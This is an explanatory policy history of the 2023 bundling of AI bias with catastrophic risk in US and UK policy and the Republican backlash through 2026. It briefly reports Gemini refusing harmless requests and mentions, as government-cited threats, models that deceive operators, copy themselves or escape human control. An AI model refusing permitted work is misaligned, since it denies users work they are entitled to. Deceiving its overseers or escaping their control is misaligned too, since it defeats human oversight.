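# The partisan backlash against joining AI bias and catastrophic risk, 2024–2026

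## AI bias, catastrophic risk and why they were joined

"AI safety" is a general term for work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. In 2023 the American and British governments used it to cover two concerns that had developed separately, AI bias and catastrophic risk. AI bias is systematic unfairness in an AI system's outputs, for instance by race or sex. American policy texts also call it algorithmic discrimination. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or a loss of human control, for instance through biological weapons, cyberattacks or systems acting on their own. Bridging means arguing that the two are parts of one problem and that governments should address them together. Bundling means putting both into one law, order, institution or definition, and unbundling means separating them again.

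For a little over a year, official policy in Washington treated AI bias and catastrophic risk together. Republicans attacked this approach as a vehicle for "woke AI", their name for AI that they say its makers have slanted towards left-wing views, especially on race and gender. President Donald Trump revoked the central executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and by June the American and British governments had both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI Safety Institutes. Since then, people who worry about catastrophic risk have had reason to ask whether the partnership harmed their work. On one account, the taint explanation, their work lost support because politicians associated it with fairness. But a new administration that disliked regulation and wanted to beat China in AI might have done much the same to a safety programme that never mentioned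 bias.

### Two kinds of harm

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a shop theft he had not committed, after facial-recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a frame of security video. Most AI bias is less dramatic and harder to see. For example, a landlord may buy an applicant's score from a tenant-screening company, whose software draws on criminal, eviction and credit records. If police and courts have treated one group more harshly, its members will tend to score worse, even though the software is never given anyone's race. In his AI order of 30 October 2023, Executive Order 14110 (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023), President Joe Biden told the housing department to issue guidance on tenant-screening systems that might break the Fair Housing Act.

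No such case existed for catastrophic risk by 2023, so the evidence had to come from tests of what existing models could do and from argument about what later ones would do. The standard example of the risk is a person with no training in biology who gets enough help from an AI model to make and release a pathogen. Biden's order used the term "dual-use foundation models" for large general-purpose models that might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered models that could mount powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control by deceiving the people in charge.

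This difference shapes the methods. Researchers studying bias can compare a system's error rates for different groups using decisions it has already made, while those studying weapons risk want an answer before release and may need secret information to get it. The UK government's plan for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), made the same distinction. Officials expected to study biased outputs partly after release, from usage data and incident reports, together with bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and society. They argued that only governments could run the national security tests, because the testers would need very sensitive knowledge.

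The two issues also drew different people. Fairness work was done by civil-rights lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists who wanted companies to answer for what their products were doing. Catastrophic risk was mainly the concern of the AI companies themselves, a few research groups funded by philanthropy and, increasingly, security officials. The two camps did not get on. When an open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a critique of language models replied that the letter ignored the harms companies were already causing. In American politics, the language of equity and civil rights was associated with Democrats, whereas fear of a homemade pathogen had no obvious party.

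### The case for bridging before 2024

Joining the two issues appealed to people who worried about catastrophe because it promised to make them more credible. Their opponents called the danger science fiction, and in 2023 nobody could point to a victim of an AI catastrophe, whereas bias already had victims. In her foreword to the plan for Britain's institute, Michelle Donelan, the Conservative minister who oversaw its founding, wrote that some risks were already harming people and were growing worse with advances at the frontier (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). The existence of others, she wrote, was "more contentious and polarising". She answered the science fiction charge by quoting the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

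Biased answers today are relevant to future harm. If a model's makers cannot predict or correct them, there is less reason to trust those makers with a far more capable model. The remedies also overlap, since outside testing and access to company models are useful against both harms. Someone sceptical that AI could cause human extinction could therefore support the institute for what it might find out about bias. Companies also linked present and future risks. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, welcomed the institute on its launch day as a way to assess current challenges as well as "potential risks from technology that does not yet exist". The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* carried his statement alongside others from the industry.

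The reasoning has a gap, because a wrongful arrest proves that AI systems fail and harm people but does not show whether a model can help make a pathogen. For catastrophic risk, bridging offered a reason to build institutions early, before the evidence on weapons or loss of control had come in.

Vice President Kamala Harris spoke about AI's dangers at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-formulated bioweapons, which people often call existential threats because they could end the human species, and she called them profound. Then she asked whether other harms were not also existential for those who suffered them. She gave four examples, without names or dates: a pensioner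 who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a public that can no longer tell fact from fiction.

Harris therefore argued that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable. She chose this breadth deliberately. A White House official's background note, which The American Presidency Project (2023) preserves, put defining AI safety first among the goals of the speech. RNZ (2023), carrying a Reuters report, described the speech as a call for a broader definition.

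So bridging helped both causes. Donelan used documented harms to make room for speculative ones. Heads of government were gathering to discuss speculative harms, and Harris used that attention to get documented ones onto the same agenda. She also announced that ten philanthropies had initially committed $200 million to causes that included workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

### What Executive Order 14110 contained

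Biden had signed his order two days earlier. It set out eight principles, and workers, competition, privacy and visas for skilled immigrants each had their own section, so the order went well beyond bias and catastrophic risk. The provisions most relevant to these two are in Sections 4 and 7.

| Section | Subject | What Biden ordered | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a)–(b) | Reporting on powerful models | Commerce to make developers report training plans, security measures and test results | Defense Production Act |
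| 4.2(c)–(d) | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Commerce to propose rules on identity checks and on reporting large training runs | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
| 4.4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Homeland Security to assess misuse; the White House science office to set up screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | Studies, contracts and conditions on research grants |
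| 7.1 | Criminal justice | Attorney General to coordinate civil-rights enforcement and report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing | Existing civil-rights law |
| 7.2 | Public benefits | Health and Agriculture departments to publish plans and guidance for states on automated decisions | Agencies' existing programmes and civil-rights offices |
| 7.3 | Hiring, housing and credit | Labor and Housing departments to issue guidance; financial regulators "encouraged" to have lenders check their models for bias | Existing housing, credit and employment law |

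The duties in Section 4.2 applied to very few companies. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The threshold for biology was lower because a much smaller model could be dangerous there. Developers had to tell the government how they were protecting the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run a copy). They also had to share the results of red-teaming, a structured search for a system's flaws, often by people acting as attackers.

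Section 7 imposed almost no new requirements on companies and consisted mostly of guidance, reports and meetings about existing laws. Civil rights needed new requirements less than catastrophic risk did. Housing discrimination was already illegal whether or not a computer did it, whereas no statute required a laboratory to tell anyone that it was training a model that could help with a weapon.

A few provisions of Biden's executive order covered both concerns. Its definition of red-teaming included the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as for misuse. Section 10, on the government's own use of AI, asked for minimum safeguards wherever a system affected people's rights or safety, and the suggested practices included checks for algorithmic discrimination. The health department was to set up a safety programme that would track clinical errors, including harm caused by bias.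 But until the government wrote its own testing guidance, the tests that laboratories had to report covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and self-replication, but not bias.

The two sections were therefore only loosely joined. A later president could have removed Section 7 and left the model reporting in Section 4 unchanged. But because both were in the same Biden order, revoking it removed the legal basis for both. Some of the resistance to Section 4 also had nothing to do with bias. Republicans in Congress objected that the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supply for national defence, was the wrong instrument for collecting information from software companies, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*. That explainer comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that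 favoured keeping the US AI Safety Institute.

### The two institutes

Britain joined the two kinds of risk first, under a Conservative government, so this version of the pairing is hard to attribute to the American left. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023 and promised that it would examine every kind of risk, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). Ministers repeated the promise at the launch on 2 November, this time naming the most extreme risk as humanity losing control of AI completely, which they called the least likely outcome.

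The institute's plan set out four areas of testing. One was dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with chemical and biological weapons. Another was societal impacts, which included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, manipulation and damage to democracy. The other two were the strength of a system's safeguards and loss of control, which included a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. Officials also gave techniques for detecting bias in training data as an example of the tools the institute might build. They gave the institute no power to regulate and no say over whether a company could release a model.

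The American institute, the US AISI, has a more complicated origin. Harris announced it in her embassy speech, and the US Department of Commerce's founding press release, *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. Its job was to support the work that Biden's order had just given the department, particularly testing the most advanced models. Its early remit also included bias. The law firm Akin's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) listed mitigating algorithmic discrimination among its tasks.

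According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Commerce created the institute under powers the department had long held, so it survived the revocation of Biden's order. Many people thought the order had created it, but Section 4, which assigned NIST its testing duties, does not mention an institute. Congress had never passed a law to establish it either, and the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) warned two days after Trump's election victory that Commerce could therefore change its scope or close it by an internal decision. The institute was also small, with $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025), about 30 employees when Trump took office. Its successor was in the same legal position when Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from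 California, said he would introduce a bill to make it permanent, as MeriTalk reported.

### Main events

- 26 October 2023: Sunak announces that Britain will found an AI Safety Institute.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1 November 2023: Harris sets out her definition of AI safety in London, and Commerce announces the US AISI.
- 2 November 2023: Britain launches its institute as the Bletchley summit closes.
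- July 2024: The Republican Party promises in its election platform to repeal Biden's order.
- October 2024: Biden makes the US AISI the government's main contact with AI developers for model testing.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 31 January 2025: The Federal Register (2025) publishes Trump's replacement order, with a review of everything agencies did under the old one.
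- 11 February 2025: Vice President JD Vance tells the Paris AI summit that he has come to talk about opportunity and not about safety.
- 14 February 2025: Britain's institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- 20 February 2025: Fortune (2025) reports on threatened layoffs at NIST that would hit the US AISI.
- June 2025: Commerce renames the US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
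- July 2025: Trump signs an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing.
- By May 2026: Australia has its own AI security centre, and an Australian analyst calls Britain's institute a template for others in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).
- Mid-2026: The administration puts export controls on two Anthropic models and delays one of OpenAI's, with CAISI on the margins of both decisions, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

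## Arguments for and against joining the two causes

Advocates who join two causes gain the supporters of both, but also the opponents of both. Whether this helps them depends on how many of each there are, and on how much people mind the cause they didn't ask for. Political scientists and economists have studied this problem in budget bills, trade talks and climate policy, and some of their findings apply directly to what the Biden administration tried with AI in 2023.

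### Counting the votes

A hypothetical legislature of 100 members is considering two proposals, one to make companies test their frontier models for dangerous abilities and one to set rules against AI bias. Each needs 51 votes to pass.

| Members who want | Number | Testing alone | Bias rules alone | Both in one bill | Both in one bill, once bias is a party issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
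| Only testing | 25 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Only bias rules | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Votes in favour** | | **65** | **50** | **55** | **45** |

Suppose 10 of the 25 members who want only testing accept the bias rules in a joint bill, and 5 of the 10 who want only bias rules accept testing. The bill passes. If one party's leaders then make opposition to bias rules a condition of party loyalty, all 25 members who want only testing oppose the bill. Testing and the bias rules both fail, even though 65 members want testing.

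Supporters of bias rules need the joint bill because those rules fall one vote short on their own. Supporters of testing gain nothing from it. Testing already has a comfortable majority, and joining would shrink that margin and add a risk of defeat. The joint bill still passes if it keeps at least six of the 25 testing supporters who might abandon it. If it loses all 25, it fails with 50 votes even if all ten members who want only bias rules back it.

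The advice reverses with different numbers. Suppose 30 members want both, 15 want only testing, 15 want only bias rules and 40 want neither. Each proposal then gets 45 votes on its own and fails, but a joint bill passes if 21 of the 30 single-issue members accept the half they do not want. People who favoured bridging in 2023 could reasonably have thought Congress resembled this second example, because no vote there had shown a majority for frontier testing.

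Economists call the exchange logrolling. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended it in 1962, arguing that it lets a voter concede on issues she cares little about in return for winning on those she cares about a great deal. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, reviewed the theory since then and concluded that vote trading is typically inefficient. They cite Kadane's 1972 point that when each proposal has majority support but also one fierce opponent, the proposals pass more easily in separate votes than as a package.

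In 1973, William Riker and Steven Brams constructed a case with three voters and six proposals. Every proposal had two supporters, so without trading all six would have passed and each voter would have come out ahead. But any two voters could do even better by swapping votes at the third's expense. After three such swaps, each of which benefited the pair that made it, all six proposals failed and every voter was worse off than if nobody had traded. A deal can please both sides and still do damage, because some of the harm falls on people outside it, who also have votes. In 2023, the people outside the deal on AI safety were mostly Republicans.

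In the American Congress, logrolling often takes the form of an omnibus bill, which combines measures from unrelated areas. Krutz (2001) explained in *Hitching a Ride* that party leaders start with a widely supported measure, such as the budget, and attach others that would probably fail alone. Members must accept or reject the whole bill, and nearly all the omnibus bills that Krutz identified became law. According to an LSE article (2014), omnibus budgets likewise get past gridlock in the Senate by assembling a broad coalition.

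Attaching small provisions to a large bill works because members debate the main part and seldom know what else is in it. Asked about the contents of a spending package in October 1998, Senator Robert Byrd replied that "only God knows what's in this monstrosity". According to Krutz, leaders do not bundle everything, partly because members resent losing their say and could vote the leaders out. An election opponent can also pick any one part of a large bill and campaign against it. By the time Senator Ted Cruz complained of NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards", bias was no longer a provision that could go unnoticed.

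Biden's order, unlike an omnibus bill, needed no votes in Congress, so joining the two causes had no downside in October 2023. No Republican had to accept the bias provisions to get the weapons provisions, so none had a stake in keeping either. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a 2025 essay on AI lobbying, calls it careless to have pushed for an order that only one party supported, and recommends endorsing only bills with sponsors from both. On that view, the mistake was relying on an order backed by one party, and a president could have revoked an order about bioweapons alone just as easily.

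### Evidence from trade and climate policy

Trade negotiators have long linked one issue to another, and the evidence from trade is more favorable to joining. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade, one of the hardest sectors to open. Japan and Europe opened their farm markets more readily when an institution tied agriculture to industrial goods. The link raised the stakes, which offset opposition at home, and the institution made the link credible. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori 2003) used game theory and reached a more cautious result. Linking a second issue to a public good, such as a clean environment, can lead more countries to cooperate on the public good but fewer to cooperate on the second issue.

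Credibility also matters to the groups asked to join. Boram Lee, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, found that environmental groups with ties to international organisations that can check compliance support putting environmental provisions into trade deals, while groups without such ties tend to oppose it. Fairness advocates had similar reason to doubt Biden's order, because its section on civil rights consisted mostly of guidance.

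Climate policy is the closest parallel, because American climate activists have deliberately joined a technical danger to social justice. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, surveyed 2,521 American adults, half liberal and half conservative. One group rated four climate policies, including a carbon tax and a requirement for carbon-free electricity. Four other groups rated the same policies, each with an addition. For the social justice group, this was a commission to monitor effects on marginalised communities, a similar commission for women and racial minorities, or a rule reserving a quarter of new infrastructure contracts for businesses owned by women or minorities.

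The social justice additions lost conservative support without significantly raising liberal support. A pause on new environmental regulations, added to please conservatives, lost liberal support without significantly raising conservative support, so the two sides moved closer together while overall support fell. Adding infrastructure or economic redistribution made no significant difference. The researchers left party labels out of the questions, so the losses came from the content alone, before any politician had attacked it.

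An earlier experiment by Bergquist and colleagues, *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (2020), tested mainly economic additions and had a different result. Adding a job guarantee, retraining for fossil-fuel workers or unionised clean-energy jobs raised support by 6 to 14 percentage points, according to Climate Advocacy Lab's summary. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gain to Democrats, with Republicans unmoved. What is added to a climate policy therefore seems to matter more than whether anything is added, and equity for particular groups seems to win less support than jobs. Both experiments measured public opinion on climate policy, not how legislators vote on AI. Anthropocene's *When it comes to climate action, beware the policy bundle* (2024) quotes the researchers' caution that their result is "not a prescription to avoid bundling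 various policies together".

### What advocates concluded after the 2024 election

Trump's victory started an argument among people who worried about catastrophic risk, and a case for separating that cause from AI bias came almost at once. In Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, written just after the election, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that "everything is everything" liberalism had already turned many Republicans against AI safety, to the point where some wanted to disband the US AISI. He used the phrase to describe using each government action to advance nearly every priority an administration has. His main example was NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which advises companies to consult environmental groups, affected communities and many others about equity and the planet. Some state bills had since made the framework a minimum standard.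 In his view, a Republican government could hire good technical people and study the major risks with the companies, which he described as an opportunity rather than a prediction.

Others gave similar advice. On 20 November 2024 Haven (2024), in *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy*, told the international network of AI safety institutes that it could keep American support by putting existential risk first and playing down bias and fairness, which Trump and Elon Musk had both denounced. Her advice relied heavily on Musk's influence with Trump. Around the inauguration Thomas Hemphill, a business professor at the University of Michigan-Flint, argued in the DC Journal that Congress should make the US AISI permanent and refocus it on physical safety instead of social issues. Those two concerns are harder to separate in a hospital than in the case of a bioweapon, because software that misses an illness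 in one group of patients is both unfair to them and physically dangerous.

Serena Oduro, policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, doubted that the two causes were still joined to any great extent. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) recalled asking at NIST's first workshop for the US AISI, in November 2023, that every working group deal with concerns such as bias, because it affects evaluation, red-teaming and synthetic content alike. NIST did not take up the request, and the proposed group on Society and Technology became one on Safety and Security. If her account is right, the institute had been setting bias aside long before Trump's return, and it was renamed anyway. Meanwhile, people harmed by biased systems lost research into some of AI's best-documented effects. Ethics scholars had complained for years that talk of extinction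 crowds out attention to present harms.

Ball could answer that Republicans were judging the president's order and NIST's framework, and that few of them would have known about a working group. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI politics, thought the reputation would outlast any such change. His *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published after the Paris summit, described safety policy as "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" but not enough for Democrats to carry it through when they won. He thought a new name would fool nobody if the requests stayed the same, and that safety advocates would have to give up some of what they had asked for in 2023. He also warned them against broad state AI bills and alliances with environmentalists or with industries where people fear for their jobs, because opponents would later hold the least popular provision against the whole movement.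 The weakness in this advice is that Leicht also thinks voters approve of safety rules without caring much about them, so a movement that turned away allies would need some other source of strength.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also starts from the public but recommends a broad coalition. It argues that people's present economic worries may be what gets extinction risk discussed. It quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who said that such worries do not mean people "don't believe in Skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits the campaign group ControlAI with using extinction arguments to win over more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties, but holds that the same arguments are wrong for building public pressure. A campaign might then focus on extinction with legislators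 and raise a wider range of concerns with voters, though legislators notice what voters are hearing.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an online essay, argues that AI safety advocates should keep to one cause. It compares them to an astronomer who has found an asteroid that may hit the Earth, but who also posts about zoning reform between television appearances, so her audience starts to doubt the asteroid. The essay blames the polarisation over climate change partly on activists who took up every other left-wing cause, and partly on fossil-fuel companies that worked to make the issue look left-wing. But the essay's warning is about unrelated opinions on housing, immigration or the Middle East. AI bias is a fault in the same systems that safety advocates worry about, often in the hands of the same companies, so the analogy does not settle whether it is a second cause or part of the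 first.

One reader replied that safety advocates had already been too wary of the left, and that if they had joined it, fewer of them would have gone to work for the companies now racing one another. The response was that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which makes it an odd ally for people who think AI could end the world, and that Republicans would hold the presidency until at least 2028.

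A third group wanted to keep a coalition but change its members. Cochrane (2026), in *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities*, called for a presidential commission on AI and the family. Its findings would shape CAISI's testing of whether models manipulate children and other vulnerable people. He cited polling by his own organisation, the Institute for Family Studies, in which 90% of Trump voters favoured mandatory safety testing. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference* describes a warmer reception than one would expect from the taint explanation, with good questions from the audience and follow-up from conservative media. However, people who choose to attend such a talk are not a cross-section of the party.

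Cochrane's programme also combines separate causes, joining national security to children's safety, jobs, privacy and electricity bills. It would attract its own opponents, starting with the companies that would have to submit to tests to win government contracts. The climate experiments give some reason to think that these issues are a better choice than equity was, at least among conservatives, but no reason to think that including them would avoid opposition.

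All of this advice assumes that the choice of partner made a difference, but it may not have. In July 2025 *Fortune* described an administration in which "accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible, had displaced both fairness experts and safety researchers. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, however, reports that Republican staffers in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to learn the administration's position. If so, advocates could have won Republican support, although that depended on a decision in the White House.

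### Four explanations of the backlash

If the taint explanation is right, Republicans would have accepted a testing programme, or opposed it less, had it never been grouped with fairness. Joining the two causes could also do harm without any taint, since Trump ended both model reporting and the civil-rights provisions with one signature.

Opposition to regulation in general, strengthened by the race against China, would have worked against both causes even if they had never been joined. For example, *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* (2024), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination and a Californian bill on frontier models, which it compared to the *Terminator*. It argued that the government should concentrate on China, and warned that the coming fight over "woke AI", however well meant,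 would drag AI policy into the culture wars. Its opposition to frontier regulation plainly did not depend on any link with bias.

The commercial explanation is that politicians did what AI companies wanted. Before Trump published his AI plan in July 2025, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, predicted that it would come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". She also expected officials to answer every objection with "But what about China?", according to AI Now Institute's *Trump's AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*. But companies supported some safety work. The DC Journal lists Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft in a coalition that asked Congress in 2024 to put the US AISI into law, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed too. If the commercial explanation is right, mandates will go and voluntary testing, which gives companies a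 helpful contact in government, will stay.

Finally, critics may have been hostile to particular people, funders and companies. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht asks why David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, repeatedly attacked effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has paid for much catastrophic-risk work. They are perhaps the least left-wing of his opponents and the friendliest to technology. Groups that campaign on jobs and present harms would have been better targets for someone who mainly disliked progressive politics. Leicht connects the choice with the tech right's habit of leaving fights it expects to lose.

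The table gives what one would expect to find if each explanation were right. The opposite finding would count against it.

| Explanation | Texts | Institutional changes | Votes | Polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taint | Critics accept weapons testing and object to bias work, or say that bias put them off | Agencies drop bias and keep or expand weapons testing | Republicans back testing bills without bias provisions and reject similar bills that have them | Republican support for testing falls when the question mentions bias |
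| Opposition to regulation, and China | Critics attack mandatory testing itself and cite cost or Chinese competition | Mandates end whatever their subject; governments with no quarrel over "woke AI" also turn from risk to growth | Republicans reject binding rules on frontier models even when bias is absent | Support falls when the question mentions cost or China, and bias makes little difference |
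| Commercial interest | Politicians repeat companies' arguments and wording | Agencies drop what costs companies money and keep what companies find useful | Legislators in both parties follow the companies' position on each bill | Voters in both parties want testing that their representatives oppose |
| Hostility to particular people | Critics name individuals, donors or companies more than policies | Officials remove people or shut out one company while others carry on the same work | Legislators reject a proposal from a disliked group and accept it from someone else | Support falls when the question names the group behind the proposal |

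Some of this evidence will fit more than one row. The 2024 Republican platform gave two explanations in one sentence when it accused Biden's order of hindering innovation and of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". Critics may also give whichever reason they think will persuade people. A company that wanted fewer rules for commercial reasons would have found "woke" a useful word in Congress. In that case, the association with bias did damage even though it wasn't the original motive.

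Institutional changes are similarly hard to interpret. The National (2026) reported that NIST had removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a body of companies, universities and civil-society groups set up alongside the US AISI. NIST said the new name reflected wider goals, including innovation and adoption. The change came a year after the institute itself had lost the word, which favours the second explanation. But someone who favours the taint explanation can argue that a bad reputation lasts, and that NIST was still distancing itself from the Biden administration.

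The effect of joining the two causes is easier to test in places and policies outside the partisan dispute. Lawfare reports that the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI and prosperity omitted AI-enabled biological threats and deepfake fraud, and describes a wider shift from risk to opportunity at other international meetings. Most of those governments had no campaign against "woke AI" to respond to. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* suggests that changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition may explain the shift. However, the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that the Trump administration kept some of Biden's policies on high-risk uses of AI, and that safety still drew some agreement between the parties. Dislike of regulation therefore cannot be the full explanation either.

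In the invented legislature, the 25 members who wanted only testing withdrew their support because of the bias rules. If 15 of them had instead opposed testing because they thought it would help China, a testing-only bill would have failed with 50 votes.

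## What Republican critics wrote, 2023–2025

In their main texts, which run from December 2023 to April 2025, Republican critics did not quite say that bias had cost catastrophic-risk work their support, nor did they quite object to bias rules while accepting tests for weapons. Donald Trump and his party complained about censorship and left-wing ideas and did not mention catastrophic risk. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas repeatedly connected bias with catastrophic risk, but he also thought the catastrophe was imaginary. Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST, and became its chairman in January 2025. Because so much of the record comes from him, it is better evidence of his reasoning than of the whole party's.

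### From the Iowa pledge to the party platform

At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the executive order on AI that Biden had signed about five weeks earlier. In the same sentence he promised to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He had first claimed that Biden's Homeland Security secretary had admitted to "weaponizing" AI against people for their political speech, according to The Post Millennial, a conservative news site.

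The background to Trump's pledge was a quarrel over social media, in which Republicans accused officials of pressing companies to delete posts the officials disliked. The pledge had nothing to do with bias, biological weapons or loss of control. Biden's order gave no agency the power to remove anyone's speech, but Trump promised to cancel all of it, including its reporting rules for powerful models, months before Cruz began to argue that those rules were "woke".

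In February 2024, images from Google's chatbot, Gemini, illustrated the complaint. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for popes and for the American founders had similar results. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained on the company's blog that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people without accounting for requests where a range made no sense. He said the system had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and were unacceptable.

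Google had been trying to correct a known bias in image generators, which learn from pictures on the internet and tend to draw a white man when asked for a chief executive. Its correction introduced another bias, which critics took as proof that fairness work meant rewriting history to suit the left. The episode gave voters a visible example of what critics called "woke AI." No federal rule had required the tuning, and the civil-rights section of Biden's order dealt with courts, benefits, hiring and housing, not image generators.

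The Republican Party put Trump's promise into its platform that July. The party condemned Biden's "dangerous" order for hindering innovation and promoting left-wing ideas, and promised to replace it with AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" (The Washington Times, 2024). It did not say what should happen to weapons testing. In January 2025 Trump's replacement order called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Fortune, 2025). Both presidents could say they opposed biased AI, but Biden meant the unfair treatment of groups of people and Trump meant a political slant in what an AI system tells its users.

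### Bias and annihilation in one list

Cruz made much of his case in a letter of 1 July 2024 to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He called "algorithmic discrimination" an "alarmist phrase" that served to justify policing, and possibly censoring, AI algorithms. Most of the letter was about staffing. The White House had announced that agencies had met all the 180-day deadlines in Biden's order, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs, and Cruz suspected that outsiders had done the work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows universities and non-profit groups to lend employees to the government while still paying them.

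Cruz gave two examples from press reports. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had paid for associates to work in the White House science office, which was working on algorithmic discrimination. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a leading figure in effective altruism, was paying for fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments. A hiring programme connected the two donors. He concluded that large technology companies were steering policy from the inside to keep out competitors.

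Cruz also quoted Biden as encouraging "rigorous regulation" of AI, then immediately described the reporting rules for powerful models. In the Federal Register text, the phrase is in the paragraph on equity and civil rights, where Biden wanted regulation to protect people from discrimination. By moving the phrase, Cruz made the reporting rules look like part of the fairness programme.

The Senate Commerce Committee met on 31 July to consider a group of AI bills, one of which would have written the US AISI into law. In his opening statement, which appears in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz described a scheme in which wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate how dangerous their products are. Their companies, he said, place former employees in the executive branch and Congress, where they write frameworks and bills for using those products responsibly.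 The companies then applaud as the government sets up a bureaucracy to protect the public, and the rules burden their smaller competitors. Cruz called this regulatory capture, which means an industry gaining control of its own regulator.

He said the new bureaucracy was supposed to stop AI from spreading disinformation, promoting bias, accelerating climate change and even causing "the entire annihilation of the human race". An opinion column in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, similarly complained that Biden's order had sections for "equity, climate change, and hypothetical existential risks".

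Cruz said that existential dangers were "all theoretical" because nobody had ever seen such damage from AI, and that the exaggeration would make the science-fiction writers Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov laugh. Advocates of bridging had hoped that documented harms would make undocumented ones more believable, but Cruz was not persuaded. His list of concerns ends with annihilation as the punchline, which makes the earlier ones sound absurd too. Fairness suffers here from its association with catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the taint explanation describes.

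Cruz did accept that some risks were real. He mentioned cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and he called his bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar against fake explicit images of real people "a tailored solution to a real problem". His examples did not include biological weapons. Supporters of a bill that dealt only with catastrophic risk would still have had to convince him that the risk existed.

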